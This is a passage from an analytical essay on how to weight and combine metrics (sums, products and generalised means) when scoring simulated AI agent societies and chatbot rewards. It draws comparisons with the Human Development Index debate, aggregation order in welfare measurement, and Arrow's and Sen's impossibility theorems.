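where a and b are the weighted scores of the two records. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if the first is higher by 1, it is 73 per cent. The program repeatedly assigns each member to the group whose weights best predict that member's choices, and then adjusts the scales and weights to fit the choices better. It also learns how to act on each group's weights and asks the members about the behaviour that results. This matters because weights that fit a fixed set of old examples may give poor guidance in situations the examples didn't cover.

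Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulated settings. In the first, firefighters balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs, and 15 simulated members had five sets of weights among them. The program found four or five groups and correctly predicted about 97 per cent of the choices it had not learned from. In the second, a car balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort, and 28 members had 14 sets of weights among them. The program found four to six groups and correctly predicted about 91 per cent of the choices.

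These members were programs that chose according to fixed weights, so the tests show only that the method can recover weights where they exist. People's choices may not fit any fixed weights. For instance, if people refuse to trade lives for output below some level of safety, a weighted sum will misdescribe their choices, no matter how many they make.

The choices also have to involve the trade-off in question. In Niranjani and colleagues' runs, survival never differs between two societies in the same environment, so no number of comparisons within those environments would help estimate its weight. Somebody would have to construct pairs in which one society loses an agent but produces more than the other.

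Of these substitutes, learned weights best predict which outcomes a particular population would choose. They can't show that the population is right, or that it has considered the people outside it. When members disagree, the method produces several sets of weights, one for each group, but an optimiser needs a single set. Somebody still has to pick one set or combine them, and knowing what each group prefers doesn't settle how much each group should count.

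## Adding or multiplying the metrics, and the Human Development Index

After choosing the weights, a researcher still has to choose how to combine the metrics. A weighted sum allows a high value on one metric to make up for a zero on another, but a product does not. Both belong to a larger family of formulas in which a single number determines how much high values can make up for low ones.

### Generalised means

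Suppose the metrics x₁, …, xₙ run from 0 to 1 and their weights w₁, …, wₙ add up to 1. Their generalised mean is

Mᵣ = (w₁x₁ʳ + … + wₙxₙʳ)^(1/r),

where the researcher chooses r. With r = 1, this is the ordinary weighted sum, or arithmetic mean. As r approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which raises each metric to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With r = −1, it is the harmonic mean. As r falls further, the weights matter less and less, and in the limit only the lowest metric counts.

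The third column of the table shows how compensability falls along the family. For two equally weighted metrics that both start at 0.5, it gives the value one must reach to keep the mean at 0.5 when the other drops to 0.25. The remaining columns apply each formula to the mill example, including the imagined run that produced 200 sacks with no thefts and ended with all eight agents dead.

| r | Mean | Other metric must reach | Constitution A | Constitution B | Run with no survivors |
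|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.690 | 0.700 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | (no usual name) | 0.84 | 0.686 | 0.684 | 0.36 |
| 0 | Geometric | 1.00 | 0.682 | 0.666 | 0 |
| −1 | Harmonic | impossible | 0.673 | 0.632 | 0 |
| −∞ | Minimum | impossible | 0.575 | 0.450 | 0 |

Constitution B scores highest only with the arithmetic mean. More agents survive under it, but it produces little flour, and this low output counts for more as r falls. A researcher who switched to a product to protect the agents' lives would therefore select the constitution under which more of them die.

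The trade-off rate also changes along the family. A small gain in metric i is worth

(wᵢ ÷ wⱼ) × (xⱼ ÷ xᵢ)^(1−r)

times as much as an equal gain in metric j. With r = 1, the second factor disappears and the rate is the same everywhere. With any lower r, a metric becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer.

In the mill, where flour and survival have equal weights, losing an agent always lowers the sum as much as losing 25 sacks. With the geometric mean, the equivalent number of sacks depends on how many agents are left. If the mill produces 100 sacks, going from eight agents to seven lowers the score as much as losing 12.5 sacks, and going from two to one lowers it as much as losing 50. No amount of flour makes up for losing the last agent. This is probably closer than the sum to how most people would want survival to count.

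The geometric mean also has a practical advantage. If a metric's lower goalpost is zero, changing its upper goalpost multiplies every society's score by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking. Lowering the upper goalpost for flour from 200 sacks to 160 reversed the result of the weighted sum, but A wins under the geometric mean in both cases. One of the theorems of social choice singles out products for a closely related reason. The lower goalpost becomes critical, however, because it determines which societies score zero.

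### The score of a society without survivors

In the 80-turn grid world of Niranjani and colleagues, all 30 societies died out, yet the evolved rules still averaged 0.458 on the Stability Score, and the run that finished both projects reached 0.500. In the earlier 40-turn version, the society under Claude's constitution had two living members and scored 0.332. The games differ in length, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the formula is the same. It scores a society that finished its projects and died out well above one with two survivors and half-finished projects.

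Multiplying the metrics would rule that out. One version raises productivity to the power 0.5, survival to the power 0.3 and the absence of conflict to the power 0.2, then multiplies the results. In the 40-turn study, this would not have changed the ranking. The scores calculated from the published averages are about 0.69 for the evolved constitution, 0.50 for Claude's, 0.39 for the helpful, harmless and honest one, and zero for Zero-Sum.

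If the metrics were multiplied, all 30 runs of the 80-turn game would score zero. The evolved societies completed 92 per cent of their projects without fighting, and one of the societies with no constitution completed 43 per cent with nine attacks or thefts, but they would all get the same score. The evolved rules' lead over both voted rules and no rules, which was highly significant when the metrics were added, would disappear.

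If every constitution scores zero, an optimiser can't use the scores to choose which one to rewrite, so it searches at random until it finds a constitution with a survivor. In this game it would never find one, because the Overseer has removed all six agents by turn 60 under any constitution.

The search program used by Niranjani and colleagues gives a candidate constitution 0.31 for passing a first check of its form, before any game starts. A candidate whose games then time out apparently keeps that score. If the metrics had been multiplied, a constitution that had never completed a game would therefore have scored higher than every constitution that had.

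As one remedy, the researcher could keep the survival metric from reaching zero by counting it as 0.01 plus 0.99 times the share of agents alive. Productivity and conflict would then still affect the scores of societies whose agents have all died. UNDP does something similar in its inequality-adjusted index, where it adds a year to everyone's schooling because one person with no schooling would make the geometric mean zero.

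But the added constant acts as a hidden weight. With 0.01, a society that finishes all its work and dies out scores the same as a peaceful one that keeps two of its six agents and finishes 12 per cent of the work. With 0.0001, the second society needs to finish less than 1 per cent to match the first. Few people would guess such trade-offs from the formula, so anyone who adds a constant should work them out.

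A finer survival metric is a better remedy here. If survival meant the share of possible turns that the agents lived through, a society that lost agents only to the Overseer would score 210 out of 480, or 0.44, and one whose agents also killed each other would score less. The product could then distinguish between these societies, and the metric would reflect deaths that a constitution can prevent.

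Using the minimum as the score also gives an optimiser little guidance, because the score rises only when the currently worst metric improves. In the mill's first run under Constitution A, survival is the lowest metric, at 0.50, so improving the flour or theft metric doesn't change the score.

### How the Human Development Index works

Economists have argued about adding and multiplying for longest in connection with the Human Development Index, or HDI. It covers health, education and income, using four metrics. The goalposts in UNDP's 2025 technical notes are:

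| Metric | Counts as 0 | Counts as 1 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years | No country was below 20 in the twentieth century, and 85 is a realistic aspiration |
| Expected schooling for children | 0 years | 18 years | Societies can subsist without schools, and 18 years usually means a master's degree |
| Average schooling of adults | 0 years | 15 years | The projected maximum for 2025 |
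| Income per person | $100 | $75,000 | Official data miss much of what very poor economies produce, and income above the ceiling shouldn't count |

The income figures are in 2021 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. The index uses the logarithm of income, on the reasoning that each additional dollar does less to expand what a person can do. The HDI was the arithmetic mean of the health, education and income indices until 2009, and has been their geometric mean since 2010.

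UNDP's notes use Benin in 2023 as an example. Life expectancy was 60.8 years, so the health index is (60.8 − 20) ÷ 65 = 0.628. Children could expect 10.4 years of schooling, and adults had an average of 3.2. These figures give 0.578 and 0.213, and the education index is their mean, 0.396. Income was $3,806 per person, so the income index is ln(3,806 ÷ 100) ÷ ln(75,000 ÷ 100) = 0.550. The geometric mean of the three indices is 0.515. The old formula would give (0.628 + 0.396 + 0.550) ÷ 3 = 0.525.

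A gap of 0.010 may look trivial, but the whole index moves slowly. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. The formula can also change a country's position. Here is Benin next to Djibouti, using the 2023 data in UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025):

| | Health | Education | Income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
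|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benin | 0.628 | 0.396 | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.515 |
| Djibouti | 0.708 | 0.306 | 0.627 | 0.547 | 0.514 |

UNDP publishes an HDI of 0.513 for Djibouti, presumably because it works from unrounded data. Djibouti ranks 175th, two places below Benin. It would rank 170th with the arithmetic mean, which penalises its low education index less than the geometric mean does.

The HDI still uses an arithmetic mean within education. UNDP says perfect substitution between the two schooling metrics seems right because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are keen to get every child into school. This choice affects Benin's HDI more than the better-known use of a geometric mean across dimensions. If the education index were also a geometric mean, Benin's would be 0.351 instead of 0.396, and its HDI would fall to 0.495.

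UNDP can multiply without the problem that a product would cause in the grid world because it deliberately set the zero goalpost for life expectancy below anything a modern country has experienced. In the grid world, every society reached the zero for survival.

### What a year of life is worth

*Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2010) accepts that the old index allowed too much substitution, but objects to the trade-offs in the new one. It argues that the new index greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries, so a little economic growth could raise a country's HDI even if its health system collapsed. It also argues that the new index values additional schooling far too highly.

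Ravallion's best-known figures show how much extra income per person would raise the HDI as much as one more year of life expectancy. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* reports $0.51 for Zimbabwe and $8,800 for Qatar.

The calculation behind such figures is short. Let I be income per person and L life expectancy. With the present goalposts, a year of life is worth

I × ln(I ÷ 100) ÷ (L − 20)

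under the geometric mean, and I × ln(750) ÷ 65 under the arithmetic mean, which is about 10 per cent of income in every country below the income ceiling. The 2023 data give:

| | Income | Life expectancy | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $3,511 | 62.8 years | $358 | $292 |
| Germany | $64,053 | 81.4 years | $6,520 | $6,740 |

Zimbabwe's figure is now hundreds of times higher than the one Ravallion found. The lower income goalpost explains most of the difference. The English School's *New HDI 2010* lists that year's income goalposts as $163 and $108,211, the lowest and highest incomes observed since 1980. For any plausible life expectancy, a value of $0.51 means that Zimbabwe's recorded income was within about $20 of the lower goalpost. Its income index was therefore close to zero, and when metrics are multiplied, a tiny gain in one that is near zero offsets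 a large loss in any other.

An income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47 years, for example, reproduce Ravallion's figure almost exactly. A year of life is then worth about $0.50 under the geometric mean and $18 under the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric mean, a country with these values could offset the loss of a year of life expectancy with income growth of 0.3 per cent. At Zimbabwe's 2023 income, it would need growth of about 8 per cent, and restoring the old lower goalpost would only reduce that to 7 per cent.

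Qatar no longer has a figure because its income is above the $75,000 ceiling. Additional income adds nothing to its HDI, so it can't make up for any loss of life expectancy.

### The case for the index

Francisco Rodríguez, who worked on the HDI at UNDP, defended it. By Ravallion's account, he argued that the implied money values are irrelevant to the index, that calculating them is even "incorrect", and that they are low in poor countries because the index gives additional income less weight as a country gets richer.

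A money value compares a year of life with a dollar, and a dollar does far more for a poor person than for a rich one. A low figure for Zimbabwe could therefore mean that an extra dollar matters more there, without implying that Zimbabwean lives count for less. In the 2023 data, a year of life is worth 23 times as much in Germany as in Zimbabwe under the HDI's geometric mean. Under the arithmetic mean the ratio is 18, which is the ratio of the two countries' incomes, so the difference in incomes explains most of the gap.

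Income differences alone can't explain the gap between Ravallion's two figures for 2010, which differ by a factor of about 17,000. Incomes could differ by a factor of at most 664, since the goalposts were the lowest and highest on record. The rest of the gap came from multiplying indices when one of them was almost zero.

Ravallion also points out that Rodríguez's position is inconsistent. Rodríguez declared trade-offs irrelevant, yet agreed that the old index was flawed because it allowed perfect substitution. How far one component can substitute for another is a question about trade-offs.

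The dispute doesn't depend on money. One more year of life expectancy adds 0.0051 to any country's HDI under the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric mean, it adds 0.0052 in Germany and 0.0042 in Benin. Health is Benin's highest index, and a geometric mean gives less weight to gains in a country's highest index.

Trading schooling against life expectancy shows the effect more clearly. Under the arithmetic mean, one more year of average adult schooling offsets a loss of 2.2 years of life expectancy in every country. Under the geometric mean, it offsets about 2.1 years in Germany and 3.4 in Benin. If life expectancy in Benin fell by three years while average schooling rose by one, its HDI would rise from 0.515 to 0.516. The argument that money values mislead doesn't apply to this example, because it involves no money.

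A defender could still say that a geometric mean should work this way, because education is Benin's weakest area and an index with limited compensability rewards improvement there. That position is coherent, but preferring a product to a sum isn't enough to establish it. It has to be defended as a judgement about schooling and lives.

Ravallion's further complaint is weaker. He found that, with the data held fixed, switching to the geometric mean lowered the HDI of low-scoring countries, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. But a geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so the switch couldn't have raised any country's score. The switch lowers a country's rank only if its three indices are more uneven than those of countries ranked near it, as Djibouti's are.

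### A proposed middle way

Ravallion proposed replacing the geometric mean with the Chakravarty index, which raises each component to a power r between 0 and 1 before adding them. It ranks countries as a generalised mean with the same r would, so it lies between the two versions of the HDI. With r = 0.5 and the income and life expectancy that reproduce his Zimbabwe figure, a year of life would be worth about $3, compared with $0.50 under the geometric mean. This is still very little, so today's more reasonable values come mostly from changes to the goalposts and the data.

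The economist Eduardo Zambrano later found that Ravallion's alternative has better trade-offs than the HDI but produces worse rankings. A formula can be better by one measure and worse by the other because a trade-off rate describes a small step from a country's present position, whereas a ranking compares countries that may be far apart.

However, calling a ranking worse requires an independent view of which country should come first. Using r = 0.5 with the three 2023 indices puts Djibouti ahead of Benin, reversing the official order. People in Djibouti live about five years longer and have two-thirds more income, while children in Benin can expect four more years at school. Neither order is obviously wrong, so for pairs like this one, judging the ranking is no easier than judging the trade-off rate.

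Ravallion is therefore right on his main point, that a composite score has trade-offs whether or not its designers calculate them, and that they should calculate and publish them. His most striking figure came more from a badly placed goalpost than from a fault in multiplication itself. The lower weight on longevity in poor countries does come from multiplying, but whether that is a fault depends on how much one wants the index to favour a country's weakest area.

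The formula's trade-offs matter more when an optimiser uses the score. UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggest using the HDI to ask why countries with similar incomes have different outcomes, and give the example of Croatia, which ranks above Kuwait with less than half its income. A strange trade-off does limited harm in such a discussion, because people can look at the components and disagree. A search for the constitution with the highest score would accept every trade the formula allows, including giving up three years of life for one year of schooling.

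### A chatbot trained on a product

*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also applies the argument for multiplying to language models. It trains a small chatbot to serve both the user and the model itself. Before replying, the chatbot writes a table of estimated payoffs to each party from answering directly, asking a clarifying question, or doing both. Training rewards the reply by √(U × L), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's.

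U and L are themselves weighted sums. U gives a weight of 0.5 to the quality of the answer, 0.3 to keeping the reasoning short and 0.2 to a suitable length. L gives 0.4 to quality and 0.2 each to length, following the required format and the payoff table. L mostly describes what a developer would want, so the name "the model's welfare" overstates what it measures.

Zhu and colleagues derive the product from three requirements. The score should treat the two parties alike and rise whenever one party gains and the other doesn't lose. It should also be zero whenever either party's welfare is zero, so that training can't neglect anyone. They consider the generalised means and conclude that the geometric mean best balances these requirements.

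The geometric mean isn't the only mean that satisfies the three requirements. The third excludes every r above 0, but the harmonic mean also satisfies all three. The second and third also contradict each other. If the user's welfare is zero and the model's rises, the second requires the score to go up and the third requires it to stay at zero. Zhu and colleagues prove the second only when both values are positive, where the third has no effect. The same problem arose for the optimiser in the grid world, and they handle it the same way, by adding a small constant.

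The protection is also weaker than it appears, because the product applies only to the two totals. A completely wrong answer that is brief, well formatted and accompanied by a good payoff table could get U = 0.5 and L = 0.6, for a reward of 0.55, which is higher than the trained chatbot's average of 0.50 on mathematics problems. Ensuring that quality could never be neglected would require multiplying by quality itself.

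The experiments look favourable at first. The chatbot trained on the product had the highest value of √(U × L) on all four kinds of test question, beating versions trained on U alone, L alone, or the average of the two. But √(U × L) is the quantity it was trained to raise, so this is roughly what one would expect. The average of U and L makes a more informative comparison, since the third rival was trained on exactly that:

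| Test questions | Trained on the average: U, L | Average | Trained on the product: U, L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.29, 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.42, 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Writing | 0.40, 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.47, 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62, 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.66, 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Safety | 0.62, 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.62, 0.82 | 0.72 |

The chatbot trained on the product also has the higher average every time. If training had worked perfectly, the chatbot trained on the average should have scored at least as high on that measure. So the product's advantage can't come from being a better definition of welfare. The product may have been easier to learn from. With U at 0.29 and L at 0.63, it rewards a small gain for the user about twice as much as the same gain for the model, which pushes training towards the side with more room to improve. Luck could also explain some of the difference,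 because Zhu and colleagues report only one figure for each method on each kind of question.

Two other details make it harder to credit the product for the results. The prompt tells the chatbot to choose the reply with the highest sum of the two payoffs, although the main text says that it maximises their geometric mean. The prompt also allows payoffs from −5 to 5, and a product doesn't work over that range because two payoffs of −2 have the same product as two payoffs of 2. The finished system therefore uses the sum in its reasoning, although its training uses the product.

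Human raters gave it 4.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.73 for a version trained only on examples and 3.46 for the original model. They didn't rate the version trained on the average of U and L, so these ratings are only weak evidence on whether to add or multiply. A direct test would be to train several copies at each of a few values of r, from 1 down to −1, and have people compare the answers without knowing which is which.

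## Whether to combine by agent or by metric first

Zhu and colleagues calculated a welfare total for each party, the user and the model, and then multiplied the totals. The Human Development Index instead averages income, schooling and life expectancy over a whole country first, and then combines the three averages.

Welfare scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each agent and a column for each metric. Agent-first scoring combines each row into a single welfare score for that agent, then combines these scores across agents. Metric-first scoring summarises each column, usually with an average, then combines the summaries across metrics.

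### Two agents and two goods

Suppose that two agents need food and shelter, and that 1 means having a good and 0 means lacking it:

| | Society X: food, shelter | Society Y: food, shelter |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Second agent | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Metric-first scoring can't separate X from Y. Each metric has the same average in both societies, so they tie whether the researcher adds the averages, multiplies them or takes the lower one.

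Suppose agent-first scoring gives an agent a welfare of 1 for having both goods, 0 for having neither, and *a* for having only one. The two agents' total welfare is 1 in X, where one agent has both goods, and 2*a* in Y, where each agent has one. Y therefore scores higher than X if *a* is above one half, and lower if it is below.

The value of a depends on whether the two goods are substitutes or complements. *On measuring deprivation and living standards of societies in a multi-attribute framework* (Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu, 2011) calls two goods substitutes if losing one does less harm to a person who has more of the other, and complements if the loss does more harm. Food and shelter are plausibly substitutes, because cold hurts a hungry person more than a well-fed one. A left boot and a right boot are complements. If the two goods were boots, a would be close to zero, and one agent in X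 could walk far but nobody in Y could.

For substitutes, Pattanaik and colleagues give two reasons to prefer Y. The agent who had nothing gains at the expense of the one who had everything, and gains more than the other loses. For complements these reasons conflict, because Y is more equal but has less total welfare. If a is 0.4, the sum is higher in X (1 against 0.8), but the minimum is higher in Y (0.4 against 0).

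The formula for an agent's welfare determines which case applies, even if the researcher doesn't consider it. *Measurement of individual and social well-being* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2021) uses the cross-derivative ∂²u/∂x∂y, where u is welfare and x and y are the amounts of two goods. It is negative for substitutes, positive for complements and zero for independent goods. A weighted sum therefore makes all goods independent, and a product of powers makes them complements. If a researcher multiplies food by shelter so that no agent can do well without both, both agents in Y have a welfare of zero. Adding up the agents' welfare then favours X, where one agent has nothing.

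### Why a better summary of each metric doesn't help

Dutta, Pattanaik and Xu (2003), in *On Measuring Deprivation and the Standard of Living in a Multidimensional Framework*, regard agent-first scoring as the sound method and metric-first scoring as a fallback for when researchers have only aggregate data. They show that the two methods are guaranteed to agree only under "extremely stringent conditions". Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu (2007), in *On procedures for measuring deprivation and living standards of societies*, summarise the result as showing that, under mild conditions, two methods with formulas of a similar form agree only when the score is the plain sum of every entry in the table, which is the same whether one adds up the rows or the columns first.

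However, agreement between the two orders is not reassuring. With a plain sum, a is one half and X ties with Y, so agent-first scoring loses its advantage.

One might hope to rescue metric-first scoring by replacing the averages with something cleverer. The 2011 paper by Pattanaik and colleagues proves that no replacement can meet three requirements together:

- **Anonymity:** exchanging two agents' entire rows doesn't change the society's score.
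- **Non-invariance:** in at least one case, exchanging two agents' amounts of a single good does change the score.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if the summary of one metric improves and no other gets worse, the score improves.

The example shows why. Suppose a metric-first rule ranks Y above X. The first agent has the food in both societies, so the difference must come from the shelter column. The rule must therefore give that column a better summary when the second agent has the shelter than when the first agent has it.

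By anonymity, Y still ranks above X if we exchange the agents' names in both societies. But the second agent now has the food in both societies, and the first agent has the shelter in Y. The rule must therefore give a better summary when the first agent has the shelter, which contradicts the earlier conclusion. The same argument works if the rule puts X above Y.

A critic would have to reject non-invariance, which is a minimal requirement. Rejecting it means holding that it never matters, for any goods or any agents, whether hardships fall on the same agent or on different ones.

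National statisticians often have to combine by metric first, because their health figures and income figures come from different surveys of different people. *The “Column-First” Approach to the Measurement of Social Well-Being and Deprivation* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2024) still gives data limitations as the reason for using this method. Researchers who simulate agent societies don't have this limitation, since their programs can record everything that happens to every agent. In the grid world, the Overseer already needs a count of each agent's deposits, but the scoring code uses only totals for the society.

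### Adjusting for inequality and counting overlaps

UNDP's inequality-adjusted Human Development Index keeps the metric-first order but changes the average taken within each dimension. It applies the economist Anthony Atkinson's inequality measure to each dimension separately, then takes a mean across the dimensions (Alkire 2016, *Measures of Human Development*). In UNDP's version, the adjustment replaces the arithmetic mean over people with the geometric mean, so a dimension on which two people score 90 and 10 counts as 30 instead of 50.

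This adjustment responds to inequality within a dimension but not to overlap between dimensions. *Cumulative Deprivation* (Decancq, 2022) describes three imaginary islands, each with two inhabitants, Robinson and Friday, scored on two dimensions of well-being. The last two columns below combine these scores in two ways. One takes geometric means throughout, as the inequality-adjusted index does. The other averages each person's two scores and then takes the geometric mean of those two averages.

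| Island | Robinson | Friday | Inequality-adjusted, metric first | Agent first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 10, 80 | 90, 20 | 34.6 | 49.7 |
| Beta | 90, 80 | 10, 20 | 34.6 | 35.7 |
| Gamma | 95, 60 | 5, 40 | 32.7 | 41.8 |

Both dimensions average 50 on every island, so a score based on ordinary averages would rank all three equally. The inequality-adjusted method ranks Gamma last because the first dimension is so unequal there. It ties Alpha with Beta, although Friday leads on one dimension in Alpha and is far behind on both in Beta. Agent-first scoring ranks Beta last. Reversing the order of the inequality-adjusted calculation would give the same result, because taking geometric means at both steps amounts to adding the logarithms of all the entries, which can be done in any order.

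Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method that does respond to overlap, which the global Multidimensional Poverty Index uses. It starts with each person, recording whether they fall below a standard the researcher sets for each indicator, such as clean water or adequate sanitation. The weights of the failed indicators add up to the person's deprivation score. In Alkire's example, a woman called Olga fails two indicators with weights of one-sixth and three with weights of one-eighteenth, so her score is one half. Anyone whose score reaches a chosen cutoff counts as poor. The index is the share of people who are poor multiplied by their average score.

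Alkire compares two societies of four people. In both, one person lacks income, one lacks education, one lacks shelter and one lacks water, but in the first society these are four different people and in the second they are the same person. With equal weights and a cutoff of one half, nobody in the first society is poor, so its index is 0. In the second, one person in four is poor with a score of 1, so the index is 0.25.

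The two indices differ only because of the cutoff. If lacking one thing were enough to count as poor, the first society would have four poor people with scores of 0.25, and both indices would be 0.25. The method also assumes that overlap is bad, which is wrong for the boots, and it records only whether someone falls below a standard, not how far below. For agents, the profile could record whether each one died early, suffered an attack or did more than twice its share of the work. A constitution under which all three happened to the same agent would then score worse than one that spread them across different agents.

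### The Rawlsian and Pareto claims for the Stability Score

Kumar and colleagues call survival the Rawlsian part of their score. They state Rawls's rule correctly elsewhere in the paper, as a minimum, but their survival metric is an average of ones and zeros. Apart from the floor at zero, the whole Stability Score equals the average over all agents of

0.5P + 0.3aᵢ − 0.2C,

where P and C are the society's productivity and conflict, and aᵢ is 1 if agent i is alive at the end and 0 if it is dead. The score therefore does have an agent-first reading, but it follows Bentham's rule, not Rawls's. Under Rawls's rule, the number of survivors would stop mattering as soon as one agent had died.

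In the grid world, the survival rate is closer to a metric for the best-off agents than for the worst-off. No constitution can save the Overseer's four victims, so the rate depends only on the two agents that last longest. A metric for the worst-off agent would be the length of the shortest life, which the Overseer limits to ten turns.

The Pareto claim has a similar fault. The proposition behind it requires that "no individual agent metric is strictly worse", but the proof covers only the three society-wide metrics.

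All three can improve while most agents do worse. Suppose that the six agents live for these numbers of turns under two constitutions in the 40-turn game:

| Agent | Old constitution | New constitution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 (killed) |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 35 (killed) | 30 |
| 5 | 38 (killed) | 40 |
| 6 | 40 | Survives |

The Overseer removes every agent that isn't marked as killed or surviving. Suppose also that there are eight attacks under the old constitution and one under the new, and that the remaining agents work harder under the new one, raising productivity from 50 to 70 per cent. Survival rises from zero to one-sixth, and conflict falls from 0.8 to 0.1. The Stability Score rises from 0.09 to 0.38, and the proposition implies that the new constitution Pareto-dominates the old. Yet four of the six agents die sooner, and the agents' combined lifespan falls from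 173 turns to 142.

The example is still a problem even if it doesn't matter which agent dies. Kumar and colleagues include this condition, anonymity, in their definition of a social welfare function. It would answer an example in which two agents simply trade places, but here the lengths of the lives also change. If we ignore names and order the lives from shortest to longest, the shortest falls from 10 turns to 2, and each of the next three also gets shorter.

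Another reply is that these agents have no welfare, and that survival matters only because dead agents do no work. If so, the average is a reasonable metric, but concern for the worst-off cannot be a reason to use it.

### Why equality can't be the only goal

Minimising inequality instead may not protect the worst-off agents. In the example from Hall and colleagues, an optimiser that minimised the Gini index would pick costs of 3 and 3 over costs of 1 and 2. The index is the average gap between all pairs of agents, including each agent's zero gap with itself, divided by twice the mean. For costs of 1 and 2, that is 0.5 ÷ 3 = 1/6, and for equal costs it is always zero.

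The index depends only on how the agents share the total cost, not on how large it is. Costs of 10 and 20 also give 1/6, and costs of 100 and 100 give zero. An optimiser can therefore lower the index by making the better-off agent worse off, even if nobody gains. If every agent has died, there is no inequality in survival. Hall and colleagues find the same fault in three other common measures, the Jain index, the Hoover index and the coefficient of variation. They accept such measures for describing a system but warn against optimising them.

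Multiplying the mean cost by one plus the Gini index avoids the problem. The outcomes then score 1.75 and 3, where lower is better. The score gets worse whenever any agent's cost rises.

Adding equality to other metrics with a fixed weight is less safe, because the score can fall when one agent gains and nobody loses. The fishing score of Shen and colleagues gives total catch and equality a weight of one eighth each. Suppose a score of this kind measures equality as one minus the Gini index and counts a catch of 600 fish as 1. Five agents catch 50 fish each, then one increases its catch to 100 without reducing anyone else's catch or changing the other metrics. The catch metric rises by 0.083 and equality falls by 0.133, so the score drops by about 0.006. If catch were multiplied by equality instead, the product would rise from 0.42 to 0.43.

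## What the impossibility theorems rule out

A researcher who scores each agent's welfare separately then has to combine those scores into one score for the society. Social choice theory studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective ranking, and it is best known for proofs that no method can do this while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. Each proof restricts the information a method may use, so the proofs usually show which information a researcher needs to add.

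### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three voters rank three options:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. An optimiser that compared candidates by majority vote could replace A with C, C with B and B with A, and repeat the cycle forever.

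In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions in their modern form:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for any rankings the voters might have.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every voter prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
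- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no voter whose preferences the group ranking always follows.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks those two.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and two voters. Majority voting violates social ordering, and methods that award points by rank violate independence.

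The three voters in the table help to explain why. By weak Pareto, the group of all three gets its way whenever its members agree. The proof shows that any group with this power contains a smaller one that also has it, down to a single voter. Suppose voters 1 and 2 have this power. Both prefer B to C, so B ranks above C. If A also ranks above C, voter 1 has overruled voters 2 and 3, who prefer C to A. If A doesn't rank above C, it ranks below B, and voter 2 has overruled voters 1 and 3, who prefer A to B.

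Suppose the collective ranking puts A above C when voter 1 prefers A and everyone else prefers C. By independence, it does so however anyone ranks the other options. Now let voter 1 rank A first, C second and B third, while the others put C above both A and B. The collective ranking puts A above C because of voter 1, and C above B because everyone agrees, so it puts A above B. The others could rank A and B either way without changing this result, so voter 1 decides that pair too. The same reasoning extends to every pair, which makes voter 1 a dictator.

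Arrow's theorem covers methods that use only rankings, not how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. Arrow thought it meaningless to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's.

### Numbers that nobody can compare

Amartya Sen proved that collecting numbers instead of rankings doesn't help if the numbers can't be compared between individuals. Hall and colleagues state his result for three or more outcomes. If a rule satisfies weak Pareto and independence, and small errors in the numbers can't overturn a clear ranking, then the rule must follow a single agent. No such rule can also treat all agents alike.

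Suppose an agent's welfare is 3 under outcome x and 5 under outcome y. If nobody knows how this agent's scale relates to anyone else's, welfare values of 0 and 1, or of 0 and 1,000, would describe the agent just as well. The gap of 2 could be informative when compared with the agent's welfare under a third outcome, but the independence condition rules out using a third outcome to rank x and y. We can therefore use only the agent's ranking of y above x, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

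### Which comparisons allow which rule

Kevin Roberts, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, worked out which rules become possible when some comparisons of welfare between agents are meaningful. Hall and colleagues sort the results into four classes. Each class is defined by the ways one could change the agents' welfare numbers without changing any meaningful information, and a rule is allowed only if those changes never alter its ranking.

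| Class | Allowed rewriting | Example of a meaningful statement | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal level comparability | One increasing function for all agents | Agent 1 is worse off than agent 2 | Welfare of the worst-off agent |
| Cardinal non-comparability | A separate stretch and shift for each agent | Agent 1 gains twice as much from x as from y | Product of gains over a benchmark |
| Cardinal unit comparability | The same stretch for all, separate shifts | Agent 1 gains more than agent 2 loses | Weighted sum |
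| Cardinal full comparability | The same stretch and shift for all | Both levels and gains compare | Average, adjusted for differences between agents |

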